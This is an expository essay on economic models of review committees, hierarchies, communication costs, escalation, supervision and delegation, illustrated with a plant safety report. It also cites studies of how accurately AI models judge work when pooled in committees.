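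Sah and Stiglitz show that a simple majority is best when reviewers are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one and accepting every project would break even. If the mix of projects is worse, approval should require more votes. A larger committee should also require more votes, but by less than one vote per added member.

The best committee size depends on how much each review costs. In this example, nine plants in ten are still safe, and a false acceptance is ten times as harmful as a false rejection. If each review costs a fiftieth as much as a false rejection, the total of harm and cost is lowest with eight reviewers, of whom five must approve. If each review costs a twentieth as much, the total is lowest with four reviewers, of whom three must approve. Sah and Stiglitz show more generally that when reviews are more expensive, the best committee is smaller and requires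 fewer votes, but its size falls by more than the number of votes required.

A hierarchy makes the same decisions as a unanimous committee but costs less, because its second reviewer reads only what the first has approved. In the plant example, a hierarchy averages 1.75 reviews per report instead of two. A polyarchy of two averages only 1.25, because most plants are safe and the first reviewer approves most of those. The committee is faster, however, because its members can all read at the same time.

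Some AI reviewers are lenient enough for the choice of k to matter a good deal. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 AI models as judges of feedback that AI models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges approved more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback, so p₂ was above 0.75. A majority vote caught 19 per cent of the invalid items. When four votes against an item were enough to reject it, the committee caught 31 per cent and still passed 95.5 per cent of the valid ones. Under the same rule, 14 judges who each caught a quarter of the invalid items independently would have caught 48 per cent. The actual committee caught fewer partly because most of its judges caught less than a quarter, and probably also because they missed many of the same items.

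*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* compares the gain from choosing k well with the gain from modelling correlation. In tests on four kinds of task, losses were 13 per cent lower than under majority voting when k was chosen from the reviewers' error rates and the loss from each of the two mistakes, assuming independent errors. They were 16 per cent lower when correlation was also modelled.

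### Shared errors, garbled messages and strategic votes

Correlation between reviewers makes a hierarchy worse at rejecting unsafe plants and a polyarchy worse at accepting safe ones. If each of two reviewers approves plants of a given kind with probability p, and their verdicts have correlation r, both approve with probability p² + rp(1 − p). At a correlation of 0.5, the hierarchy of two accepts 20 per cent of unsafe plants instead of 9, and the polyarchy accepts 88 per cent of safe ones instead of 96. The two structures differ only when the reviewers disagree, and correlation multiplies the share of such cases by 1 − r. If r is the same for safe and unsafe plants, the better structure therefore stays the same, but its advantage shrinks. As the correlation approaches 1, every voting rule behaves more like a single reviewer, so combining verdicts can no longer make screening perfect.

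If reviewers' errors are more strongly correlated on bad projects than on good ones, unanimous approval may mean that they all made the same mistake. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* gives an example with nine reviewers in which unanimous approval is weaker evidence of quality than eight approvals and one refusal.

The model also assumes that every yes or no is passed on accurately. Sah argues that perfect decisions would be out of reach even if staff cost nothing, because people distort what they pass on. Whether that is true depends on where the distortion occurs. If a clerk independently misrecords one vote in ten, the effect is the same as using weaker reviewers, with approval rates of 74 and 34 per cent, and adding reviewers can compensate. But no number of reviewers can compensate for someone who misreports the final verdict, as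 von Neumann found with his unreliable components.

Reviewers may also change how they vote once they know the rule. In the unanimous committee of seven, a reviewer's vote matters only if the other six have approved. In the plant example, those six approvals should outweigh her own doubts unless a false acceptance is more than 925 times as harmful as a false rejection. If she reasons this way, she will approve whatever she thinks of the report, and her review will add no information. Sah and Stiglitz prove that reviewers will vote honestly if p₁ is at least one half, p₂ is at most one half, and they are not both exactly one half. But their proof only compares following one's own judgement with voting against it, and doesn't consider voting the same way regardless of it.

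*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984), a working paper that became a journal article in 1986, models reviewers who choose how strict to be. Nobody checks what a reviewer in a polyarchy approves, so in the case the paper solves, these reviewers set a higher bar than reviewers in a hierarchy. The people who propose projects also respond to the structure by producing more of whatever is likely to pass.

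Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2021), in *Context and Aggregation*, tested some of these predictions in a laboratory with 176 people. Participants learned to tell good images from bad ones by the size and position of a circle, then judged 200 images, alone or in pairs. Over the last 50 images, people working alone accepted 47 per cent, hierarchies of two accepted 37 per cent, and polyarchies of two with individual payoffs accepted 60 per cent. These differences were in the predicted direction.

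The size of the effect matched the prediction less closely. People working alone accepted 11 per cent of bad images. If the same people had judged independently in pairs, hierarchies would have accepted about 1 per cent and polyarchies about 21 per cent. The actual figures were 7 and 24 per cent. Christensen and colleagues conclude that people in hierarchies changed both how strict they were and how well they told good from bad, while people in polyarchies generally did not. Borderline images that fooled both members of a pair may also explain some of the gap. The values of p₁ and p₂ measured on reviewers working alone poorly predicted how many bad images a hierarchy would accept.

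### When reviewers see different parts

All of these models assume that every reviewer judges the whole project, which is no longer true when the project is split among them. Suppose the report has seven pages with one claim on each, and the plant is safe only if all seven claims are true. Each of seven reviewers reads one page, and approves true claims 80 per cent of the time and false ones 30 per cent of the time. If one claim is false, the other six reviewers each read a true claim, and the more accurate they are, the more likely they are to approve.

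| Approvals required | Safe plants accepted | Unsafe plants accepted, everyone reads everything | Unsafe plants accepted, one page each and one false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 97% | 13% | 93% |
| 5 of 7 | 85% | 3% | 73% |
| 7 of 7 | 21% | 0.02% | 8% |

When each of seven reviewers reads a different page, a committee vote is nearly useless, because the six who never saw a false claim can outvote the one who did. A polyarchy is even worse. Unanimity gives that one reviewer a veto, but unanimous approval is much weaker evidence than it seems. If all seven reviewers read everything, their approvals multiply the odds of safety by 2.67⁷, or 959. If they read one page each, their approvals multiply the odds against a single false claim by only 2.67, because only one of them could have caught it. Adding pages and reviewers doesn't raise this figure.

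Requiring approval on every part also rejects a great deal of good work. Sah describes firms that split the job of evaluating an innovation among technical, marketing and financial staff and give each group a veto. He worries that this lets too few new ideas through.

The remedy is again to put a panel on every page and require every panel to approve. If each page has seven reviewers and needs four approvals, the 49 reviewers together accept 79 per cent of safe plants and 10 per cent of plants with one false claim. The perfect-screening result then applies to each page, and with enough reviewers both kinds of mistake become rare. Independence still matters mainly among people who read the same page.

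This works only if the flaw is on a single page. In the example of the two valves that share a vent pipe, every claim is true but the plant is unsafe. The reviewers approve each page as often as they would for a safe plant, so for the report as a whole p₁ equals p₂. The perfect-screening result requires p₁ to be larger than p₂, and when they are equal, no number or arrangement of reviewers helps. Limiting reviewers to yes-or-no messages also does more harm here than when they had all read the same report. The reviewer of valve A's page may well have noticed how much of the pipe that valve can fill, but she cannot use a yes or no to pass that figure to someone who could add it to valve B's.

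## Economic models of what communication costs

The reviewer of valve A could prevent the accident with the vent pipe if she could say slightly more than yes or no. Team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s, can be used to calculate how much a longer message would help. The members of a team want the same result, but each sees only part of the situation and acts without knowing everything the others have seen. Garicano and Prat (2011) explain the method in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*. It is to find the best rule for each member to follow, given who learns what, and then compare the results when different members learn different things.

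Suppose that in a fire each valve fills some share of the vent pipe, that every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, and that the two shares are independent. The plant is safe if they add up to 100 per cent or less, which happens half the time. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the best rules give these results:

| What the reviewers may tell each other | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|
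| Nothing: B's reviewer decides from valve B alone | 25% |
| Each says yes or no, and the plant opens if both say yes | 17% |
| A's reviewer sends B's reviewer one of two words, and B's reviewer decides | 12.5% |
| The same with ten words | 2.5% |
| The same with the exact figure | 0% |

In the second row, each reviewer should approve a valve that fills up to two thirds of the pipe. With a limit of one half, two approvals would guarantee that the plant is safe, but half of all safe plants would be turned down. In the third row, the best two words are "less than half" and "more than half". A single word helps more here because B's reviewer can combine it with her own exact figure.

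At a limit of two thirds, neither reviewer can improve the result by changing only her own rule. Marschak and Radner call this person-by-person optimality. The best set of rules always has this property, but a bad set can have it too. If two engineers both work in inches when both should use millimetres, neither gains by switching alone.

Garicano and Prat also describe management by exception, in which people work alone until somebody sees something abnormal and calls a meeting. Suppose each reviewer reports only whether her valve fills more than half the pipe. Two low reports mean the plant is safe and two high ones mean it is unsafe, so the reviewers need to meet only when their reports differ, which happens in half of cases, and the verdict is always right. Whether this is better than always sending the exact figure depends on the cost of a meeting, which the modeller has to supply because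 team theory gives only the benefit.

### Where to cut the question

In *A Partial Theory of the Optimal Organization of a Bureaucracy*, Crémer (1980) used this approach to ask which of a firm's units belong in the same division. Each unit's costs vary unpredictably. Units in the same division see one another's costs and adjust their deliveries accordingly, but the firm must fix deliveries between divisions in advance. The best grouping makes deliveries between divisions vary as little as possible.

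The harm from assigning two units to different reviewers depends on how much the deliveries between the units vary, not on how large they are. Suppose a plant's boiler sends its reactor 100 tonnes of steam a day, give or take a tonne, while the reactor sends the waste unit anything from 0 to 10 tonnes of residue. If one reviewer can take only two of the three, she should take the reactor and the waste unit. The boiler's reviewer can rely on the figure of 100 tonnes in her instructions. Similarly, separating the seals on page 31 from the operating temperature on page 4 does little harm if nearly all plants run at the same temperature, because the reviewer who sees only the seals will usually guess the temperature correctly.

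Sometimes every way of dividing a problem separates parts that affect each other unpredictably. Garicano and Prat discuss a model by Qian, Roland and Xu of a firm such as a carmaker, which has to fit engines to car bodies and saves money by using the same transmission in every car. Grouping staff by car model makes it easier to fit engines to bodies but harder to share transmissions, while grouping them by function does the reverse. Reviewers of a plant report face a similar choice between dividing it by area and by discipline. An electrician who reads everything about wiring may notice that two areas depend on the same backup generator, but may not learn that one of the cables runs past a hot pipe.

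Crémer's rule also assumes that whoever divides the work knows which interactions are unpredictable. When nobody understands the whole question, this may be the hardest thing to find out.

### Trees that add and compare

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, added the work of reading to the model. He treated managers as processors with limited capacity, and judged an organisation by how many of them it needs and how long it takes to reach a decision.

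Suppose reviewers want the highest pressure reported anywhere in 64 pages. Reading a page, or a colleague's result, and comparing it with the highest figure so far takes one unit of time. One reviewer needs 64 units. Eight reviewers can read eight pages each, after which four report to the other four, then two to the other two, and finally one to the last. When P reviewers share N pages equally and P is a power of two, this takes

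```
N/P + log2(P)
```

units of time. Eight reviewers need 11 units, 16 need 8, and 32 need 7. With 64 reviewers it still takes 7, because the time saved on reading goes into the extra round of reports.

In Radner's tree, the person at the top also reads pages and takes reports directly from people at several levels, so she is never idle. A conventional tree of seven people on three levels, where only the bottom four read pages, would take 20 units.

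Bolton and Dewatripont (1994), in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, study organisations that can reduce reading time by letting people specialise in one kind of information. Sharing the work is efficient when this saves more time than people spend absorbing each other's messages. If new material keeps arriving, the fastest tree for one batch may not handle the most batches. Garicano and Prat illustrate this with four items:

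| Arrangement | Time to an answer | Total working time | New batch every |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two people, one of whom reports to the other | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Two readers and a coordinator | 4 | 6 | 2 |

According to *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, extra administrators are valuable in these models because they finish a task sooner or handle tasks that arrive faster, though one person with enough time would reach the same answer.

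That changes once people make mistakes. In Schulte and Grüner (2003), *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, a manager comparing two items sometimes discards the better one. If this happens in 5 per cent of comparisons, a single reviewer of the 64 pages finds the highest pressure only 29 per cent of the time. Eight reviewers in Radner's tree find it 69 per cent of the time, and 32 find it 74 per cent of the time. More reviewers do better because the highest figure goes through fewer comparisons on average, as in a knockout tournament. With 32 reviewers, it goes through six wherever it starts. With one reviewer, it goes through 63 if it is on the first page, and about 32 on average.

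The conventional tree of seven succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Schulte and Grüner prove that Radner's tree is faster and more accurate than the two balanced trees they compare it with, so its designer doesn't have to trade accuracy for speed.

All these results depend on an operation that gives the same answer however people group the items. Adding qualifies, and so does finding a maximum, since the highest of 64 figures is also the highest of the eight group maximums. Judging whether a plant is safe does not qualify, because two halves that are each safe can be unsafe together. Reviewers can sometimes solve this problem by reporting more detail. If they report only that valve A fits and valve B fits, nobody can tell whether the pipe can serve both. If they report that each valve uses 60 per cent of the pipe, those shares can be added at each level of the tree, and the total of 120 per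 cent shows that it can't. Someone must first realise that reviewers should report the share of the pipe.

That is harder when nobody knows which pages interact. A hundred pages make 4,950 pairs. If ten coordinators take ten pages each, only 450 of those pairs fall within one coordinator's group. The other 4,500 can be compared only through the summaries that reach the chief reviewer.

Dessein and Santos (2003) note in an early draft of *Adaptive Organizations* that most models of processing hierarchies assume tasks don't depend on each other. They cite one exception, Vayanos's *The decentralization of information processing in the presence of interactions* (2003). It models an organisation that assembles a portfolio of risky assets, where aggregation loses useful information and one person's decisions affect another's. Finance has many cases like the two valves. Correct figures for the risk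 of each of two funds aren't enough to work out the risk of a mix of them. If each fund rises or falls by 10 per cent, an even mix does the same when they move together, but stays flat when they move in opposite directions.

### How far to act on what only you can see

When tasks depend on each other, a specialist who learns something new may do harm by acting on it. The published version of *Adaptive Organizations* (Dessein and Santos, 2006) cites an account of camera design at Kodak, where several groups worked on different parts at the same time. The parts usually failed to fit together, because the groups made changes, often improvements, without telling each other.

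Suppose ten reviewers each write one chapter of a joint safety assessment. Each chapter depends on a figure that only its reviewer can check, and the other nine chapters use that figure too. Everyone starts from a list of standard values. If a reviewer finds that her figure is higher than the standard value and uses the true one, her chapter improves. But colleagues who miss her message about the change will still use the standard value, so their chapters will contradict hers.

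Let d be the difference between the true and standard values, and let x be how far she moves from the standard value towards the true one. Falling short of the truth costs a(x − d)², where a is the weight on getting her own chapter right. There are n tasks and each worker does t of them, so n − t tasks belong to other people. For each of those tasks, her message arrives with probability p and her colleague matches her value exactly. Otherwise he keeps the standard value, and the mismatch costs bx², where b is the weight on coordination. She doesn't know which messages arrived, so she minimises the expected cost:

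```
a(x − d)² + b(n − t)(1 − p)x²
```

Setting the derivative to zero gives the fraction of the difference that she should act on:

```
x/d = a / (a + b(n − t)(1 − p))
```

| Tasks per worker, out of ten | Fraction if 90% of messages arrive | Fraction if 50% arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 18% |
| 2 | 56% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 29% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The table gives equal weight to accuracy and coordination. When half the messages get lost, a specialist with one task should make less than a fifth of the correction she knows to be right, because a larger one would make the overall assessment worse. A consistent set of chapters may therefore mean that every reviewer has kept to the standard values despite knowing more accurate ones.

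Uncertainty favours broader jobs because it increases the cost of holding back. Putting the best x back into the formula gives an average loss per task of

```
a × variance × (1 − fraction)
```

where the variance measures how widely true values scatter around the standard one. A worker with more tasks can act on more of what she sees, since she never has to send herself a message. That benefit grows in proportion to the variance. The drawback of a broad job is that people are less practised at each task, and in the model this costs the same however uncertain the work is. At some level of uncertainty, the benefit becomes larger than the cost.

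When half the messages arrive, most of the benefit comes from the last few tasks added to a worker's job. Moving from one task per worker to five raises the fraction by 10 percentage points, while moving from five to ten raises it by 71. Unless the cost of broad jobs rises just as steeply, a compromise will often be worse than either extreme. Dessein and Santos conclude that organisations tend to be either rigid and specialised or flexible with broad jobs. An assembly line is rigid and specialised, with tasks that depend on each other completely and are coordinated by scripting every movement.

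As communication improves, the benefit of giving each worker more tasks first rises, then falls. If no messages arrive, moving from one task per worker to five recovers 7 per cent of what the team loses by ignoring local information altogether. It recovers 15 per cent if 85 per cent of messages arrive, but only 3.5 per cent if 99 per cent arrive. When communication is very poor, everybody follows the plan, so there is little to coordinate. As it improves, people act more on what they see, so each lost message does more damage. The benefit of broader jobs falls once messages are so reliable that few are lost.

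In their draft, Dessein and Santos say they knew of only one empirical study of coordination within organisations, a 1976 survey of a large employment agency by Van de Ven, Delbecq and Koenig. Units relied more on rules and managers when their work was more predictable, and more on colleagues adjusting to each other when it was less so. This fits the model, but the survey covered only one agency, so it's unclear how general the pattern is.

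*Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016) studies organisations whose members have little attention for each other's messages. It finds that the best organisation uses communication to coordinate only a few tasks and lets the rest follow a plan. On this account, a chief reviewer with a free hour should spend it with the two or three reviewers whose findings affect the most pages, and let the others rely on the standard values.

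### Shared vocabularies

A message can arrive and still be too vague to help. *Language and the Theory of the Firm* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat, 2006) models a salesman who hears a client's problem and describes it to an engineer. The two can learn only a limited number of words. Each word covers one or more possible problems, and the engineer has to search through all of them to find the client's.

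Suppose there are three possible problems and only two words. One problem accounts for 60 per cent of cases and the others for 20 per cent each. The best code uses one word for the common problem and the second word for the other two. The engineer then searches one possibility 60 per cent of the time and two possibilities 40 per cent of the time, or 1.4 on average. If a rare problem had its own word instead, the average would be 1.8. Crémer and colleagues prove that, in general, an efficient code has precise words for frequent events and vague words for unusual ones.

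This result is awkward for safety reviews, where unusual events may be the most dangerous. In the model, the engineer always identifies the problem eventually, so a vague word only delays them. But a busy chief reviewer who reads "other issues" may not search for the problem at all.

If a second salesman and engineer most often face a problem that the first pair rarely sees, they also average 1.4 searches with a code of their own. If both pairs share a code, only one of the two common problems can have its own word, so one pair still averages 1.4 but the other averages 1.8. The overall average rises to 1.6.

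A shared code lets the pairs help each other. Suppose each salesman finds either no clients or two in a week, with equal probability, and each engineer can serve only one. Working separately, the two engineers serve an average of one client a week between them. If each can take the other's extra client, they serve 1.5. Let c be the cost of searching one possibility, as a share of what a client is worth. The model requires c to be above one third, since otherwise an engineer could afford to search all three possibilities without being told anything. Separate codes earn 1 − 1.4c a week and a shared code earns 1.5 × (1 − 1.6c), so the shared code is better when c is below one half. When searching is more expensive than that, the pairs should keep separate codes, because precise words matter more than mutual help.

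Separate vocabularies are most dangerous when people don't realise they have them. Crémer and colleagues describe how two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq on 14 April 1994, killing everyone on board. Investigators found no individual guilty. The Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" and the Army did not, so the fighter pilots expected no American helicopters in the no-fly zone, and the helicopter pilots did not think they were breaking any order by being there. The two services also used the same abbreviation for opposite areas and interpreted the rules for electronic identification differently.

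A manager who knows both groups' vocabularies can translate between them. Each group can then keep its precise words, but the organisation has to pay the manager. If her salary is low enough, translation is best when vague messages are moderately costly. A shared code is better when they cost little, and the groups should work separately when they cost a lot. Crémer and colleagues point to the B-2 bomber as an example of a shared code. Four companies designed it using one database and one set of definitions for parts, so their engineers could work together directly, with less need for a single authority above them.

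### When a team should want members who err alike

People who train together tend to share a vocabulary, but they also tend to share mistakes. Prat (2002), whose result Garicano and Prat summarise, compares teams whose members see the world in the same way with teams whose members see it differently. If each person's action is worth more when colleagues act similarly, the team should be uniform. If similar actions are worth less together, the team should be mixed, provided that neither type of person is better than the other.

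It is better for two people's mistakes to coincide when both must be right, as with the designers of a plug and its socket, and to differ when only one must be right, as when both search for the same fault. Garicano and Prat suggest that this is why armies give officers long, shared training while innovative firms look for people with varied backgrounds.

A review that puts a panel on each page needs both kinds of team. Suppose a report has two pages, each judged by majority vote of a three-person panel, and the overall verdict is right only if both panels are right. The reviewers come from three engineering schools. Graduates of the same school are either all right or all wrong about a given report, whichever page they read. Each school is wrong on 20 per cent of reports, independently of the others.

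| Who reads the two pages | Overall verdict right |
|---|---|
| Page 1 all from one school, page 2 all from another | 64% |
| All six from one school | 80% |
| Six reviewers who err independently | 80% |
| One graduate of each school on each page | 90% |

The last arrangement uses different schools within each panel, so a vote can correct one school's mistake. It uses the same three schools on both pages, so the mistakes that voting doesn't correct fall on the same reports. Real graduates of the same school will agree less than assumed here, and the advantage shrinks as their agreement falls.

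## Economic models of delegation and escalation

An organisation can use escalation instead of assigning a panel to every page, so that its experts see only the claims that weak reviewers refer to them. In 2000 Luis Garicano modelled firms that work this way, and Garicano and Prat present a simplified version of his model.

### Who should learn what

In the model, workers can't tell in advance what knowledge a problem will need. If they could, they would send it straight to the right specialist. Some problems are more common than others, and each takes the same effort to learn to solve, so workers learn to solve the common ones first. Someone who works alone stops learning when the next problem is too rare to be worth the effort.

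A helper changes this calculation. Workers ask her about any problem they don't know how to solve, and each question takes up her time whether or not she has the answer. She is fully occupied when

```
workers × share of problems passed on × time per question = 1
```

If workers pass 30 per cent of their problems to an expert, and each of those problems takes half a unit of her time, she can serve 1/(0.3 × 0.5), or between six and seven, workers. Because she uses her knowledge for all of them, it is worth her learning to solve problems that are too rare for any one worker to learn.

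To see what happens when costs change, suppose that problems become rarer along an exponential curve, and that a person working alone would learn to solve 82 per cent of them. If the team chooses what to learn so as to get the most output per person, after the cost of learning, these are the best arrangements:

| | Workers solve alone | Workers per helper | Solved in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a unit of time per question | 70% | 6.7 | 97.2% |
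| Questions take half as long | 46% | 7.4 | 97.5% |
| Learning costs half as much | 84% | 12.9 | 99.3% |

When communication becomes easier, workers learn less, because asking for help becomes easier than learning. When knowledge becomes easier to acquire, workers learn more and helpers intervene less. Garicano and Prat cite plant-level data from several countries, collected by Bloom and colleagues, that fit this pattern. Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimate that organising lawyers into such hierarchies raises the output of the US legal industry by at least 30 per cent. They get that figure by fitting a model of this kind to lawyers' earnings, so its accuracy depends on the model's.

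A principal at the top of such a hierarchy sees an unrepresentative sample of the work. In the first row of the table, fewer than 3 per cent of problems get past the helper, and they are the rarest ones. The principal can learn very little from them about how well the workers handle the rest.

### Reviewers who don't know they are wrong

Garicano's model assumes that workers always know when they have failed. This is reasonable for someone repairing a pump, who can see that it still doesn't run, but a reviewer who wrongly approves a claim gets no such signal.

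Suppose reviewers working alone would get 30 per cent of claims wrong, and a helper who takes half a unit of time per claim is always right. The results depend on how well the reviewers can identify their own mistakes:

| What reviewers pass on | Share of claims passed on | Reviewers per helper | Claims wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All their errors and nothing else | 30% | 6.7 | 0% |
| Half their errors and nothing else | 15% | 13.3 | 15% |
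| 90% of their errors and 40% of their correct answers | 55% | 3.6 | 3% |
| Half of everything, at random | 50% | 4 | 15% |

In the second row, reviewers recognise only half their errors, so they ask fewer questions and one helper can serve twice as many of them. This makes the organisation look more efficient than in the first row, but 15 per cent of its answers are wrong, and a more capable helper would not correct them because she never sees them. If a conclusion depends on ten such claims, all ten verdicts are right only 20 per cent of the time.

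More cautious reviewers, as in the third row, catch more errors. But they also pass on to the helper many claims they had judged correctly, so the helper can serve only about half as many people as in the first row.

The helper could instead keep her original 6.7 reviewers and use the time she saves for spot checks. When they recognise half their errors, she has half her time free, which is enough to check about 18 per cent of the answers they don't escalate. If she picks these at random, the final error rate falls from 15 per cent to 12. The gain is modest, but the checks also let her estimate how many errors the reviewers are missing. She can't estimate this from the number of escalations, which falls both when reviewers improve and when they become overconfident.

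### What is left after five handoffs

Claims that reviewers do pass on can still get garbled on the way up. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies, and assumed that these fractions multiply from one level to the next. If each handoff preserves 90 per cent of the content, five handoffs preserve 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. If questions lose a tenth at each of the five handoffs down and answers lose a tenth at each of the five back up, 35 per cent is left.

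Williamson took his evidence from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people retell a passage one after another. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings, and some opinions turned into their opposites. In another experiment, 18 people each redrew the previous person's drawing, and an owl became a cat. Participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, quote a 2014 review that found the same pattern in nearly every such experiment. Written reports should change less than stories retold from memory, but summarizing a report is also a form of retelling, and the writer may be just as unaware of what she has changed.

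Williamson used these losses to explain why firms don't grow indefinitely. Suppose every manager directs five people, everyone earns the same wage, and a worker who carries out the top person's intentions perfectly produces output worth twice that wage. Each new level multiplies the number of workers by five and the value of each worker's output by 0.9. Measured in wages, profit is 9.5 with three levels, 26 with four and 39 with five. With six levels, the firm loses 215, because each worker's output is worth 1.18 wages, while her wage and her share of the managers' wages come to 1.25.

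Larger groups need fewer levels. With groups of ten, the 100-page plant report needs two handoffs, which preserve 81 per cent. With groups of five it needs three, which preserve 73 per cent. Coordinators in smaller groups have more time for each report, so they may garble less of it. But they would have to preserve more than 93 per cent at each handoff to make up for the extra level.

The multiplication assumes that nobody corrects the summaries along the way. A chief reviewer who reads page 31 herself bypasses every handoff, so she can estimate how much the summaries are losing by checking even a few original pages. Records from banks and investment funds provide useful evidence of how much real organisations lose or gain by adding levels.

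### Whether people know when someone is watching

Williamson took the loss at each level as given. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, examined one possible cause, people slacking off when nobody checks them, and found that it need not limit the size of a firm.

Mookherjee (2009) sets out their argument in *Incentives in Hierarchies*. A supervisor divides her time among several workers and docks the pay of any worker she catches idling for the time spent idle. If the workers can't tell when she is watching, a moderate chance of getting caught keeps them all working for most of the week. Her manager can supervise her and her peers in the same way, and so on up the hierarchy. Each level works as hard as the one below it, however many levels there are. Profit then grows without limit as the firm adds levels, provided that an owner with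 no middle managers earns more by supervising than by doing the work herself.

If workers know when the supervisor is watching, they work only then. To keep ten people working for 80 per cent of the week, supervisors have to spend eight working weeks watching them. Somebody has to watch the supervisors for all of that time too, and the same holds at every level, so the owner would need to spend eight working weeks watching every week, however many levels there are.

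Calvo and Wellisz's result has been controversial. Qian (1994) restores a limit to firm size by assuming that output depends directly on the effort of every supervisor in the chain, and that nobody can be made to work all the time. Mookherjee objects that this assumes the loss between levels without explaining it. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject Calvo and Wellisz's result altogether and say that Camacho and White refuted it mathematically in 1981. Mookherjee, however, outlines a proof of the result and cites two later papers that reach similar conclusions under more realistic assumptions.

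The dispute matters less for reviews than it may seem, because Calvo and Wellisz studied effort, while Bartlett studied accuracy. Unpredictable checks can keep every reviewer and coordinator working hard, but hard-working people can still introduce errors like those in Bartlett's experiment, where a drawing of an owl became a cat as people successively redrew it from memory.

Calvo and Wellisz also assume that supervisors report honestly what they see. Mookherjee describes a model by Tirole (1986) in which a supervisor can't invent evidence but can hide it, and the worker may pay her to do so. The owner can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor for damaging evidence, but the reward has to be at least as much as the worker would gain from having the evidence hidden. A supervisor who earns the same whatever she reports has no reason to refuse the worker's offer. If she reports that she found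 nothing wrong, the owner can't tell whether she looked and found nothing or was paid to keep quiet.

### Why reports become vague

A reviewer may mislead the principal without being bribed if she wants a different decision. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses what such a reviewer will say when she faces no penalty for lying and the principal can't check her report. It proves that she will in effect reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

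Suppose the plant's safety repairs could cost anywhere from nothing to $10 million, with every amount equally likely, and only the reviewer knows the amount. The owner wants to spend exactly what is needed, but the reviewer is more cautious and always wants her to spend $1 million more. If the owner believed exact figures, the reviewer would add $1 million to each. The owner would expect this and subtract $1 million, so the reviewer would add more, and soon the owner would learn nothing from exact figures.

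The reviewer can credibly say only whether the repairs will cost less or more than $3 million. The owner then spends the average for that range, $1.5 million or $6.5 million. If the true cost is exactly $3 million, the reviewer would like the owner to spend $4 million, which is equally far from both amounts. She prefers the smaller amount if the true cost is below $3 million and the larger if it is above, so she has no reason to lie.

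Wolitzky (2024) derives the general rule for this case in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT. Each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the difference between what the two people want. Here the ranges are $3 million and $7 million wide. Because the reviewer is known to exaggerate, high figures are harder to believe, so the report is vaguest about the plants that need the most work.

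### When to hand over the decision

The owner could also let the reviewer decide how much to spend. She would then overspend by $1 million every time, but no information would get lost. Dessein compared these two options in 2002, and Dessein and Holden (2021), in *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents*, summarise his reason for sometimes preferring delegation, which is that keeping decisions at the top distorts the information sent there. In the repairs example, if the harm from a mistake grows with its square, the comparison comes out like this:

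| Extra spending the reviewer wants | Ranges she can credibly report | Typical error if the owner decides | Error if the reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million | 7 | $0.57 million | $0.1 million |
| $1 million | 2 | $1.76 million | $1 million |
| $2 million | 2 | $2.47 million | $2 million |
| $3 million | 1 | $2.89 million | $3 million |

In this example, the owner does better by letting the reviewer decide in every row where her report contains any information. In the last row, their interests differ so much that the owner does slightly better by ignoring her and spending $5 million every time.

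Whether the owner delegates the decision or asks for a recommendation matters less when the only question is whether to open the plant. If she always follows the recommendation, she has in effect delegated the decision, even if she formally approves it, because the reviewer recommends opening the plant in exactly the cases where the reviewer would have opened it.

A biased source can answer some questions more credibly than others. Wolitzky discusses a seller with two products who wants the buyer to take either one and doesn't care which. The buyer would learn nothing from praise for both, but can believe the seller about which is better. In his example, this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and the buyer benefits too. Similarly, an owner can believe an engineer's ranking of two repairs if the engineer wants one funded but doesn't care which. Wolitzky questions how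 robust this result is, since even a slight preference for one product could lead the seller to rank them dishonestly.

A second reviewer can also help. If both reviewers know the truth and the owner can respond to any disagreement with a decision that both dislike, each does best to be honest as long as the other is. This is another use for redundancy, but it works less well on hard claims, where honest reviewers often disagree and would be punished for it.

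### Formal authority without knowledge

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. In their model, a subordinate looks for a good project and recommends one to a principal, who may also investigate and can always overrule him. If she has learned nothing, she approves his recommendation rather than choose a project herself, because some projects are disastrous and she can't tell which. He then has real authority, although she keeps formal authority.

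Suppose the principal finds out for herself which project is best 10 per cent of the time, and the subordinate finds his own favourite 80 per cent of the time. His recommendation then decides the outcome in 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, of cases, even though she formally makes every decision.

Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. A principal with more subordinates has less time to investigate each proposal, and one with an urgent decision may not investigate at all. They note that outside examiners who get involved only once a thesis is finished usually have to accept it. The chief reviewer of the plant report is in a similar position if she receives ten summaries the day before the plant is due to open.

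More checking isn't always better, because a subordinate who expects the principal to decide for herself has less reason to search. Suppose he would find his favourite project 90 per cent of the time if she never investigated, and that his success rate falls in proportion to her chance of learning the answer herself, so a 20 per cent chance lowers it by a fifth, to 72 per cent. His favourite is worth 70 per cent as much to her as her own. If she never investigates, she gets 63 per cent of the best possible value on average. If she learns the answer herself 20 per cent of the time, she gets 60 per cent, even before counting the time she spends. Investigating leaves her better off only if she succeeds more than 41 per cent of the time.

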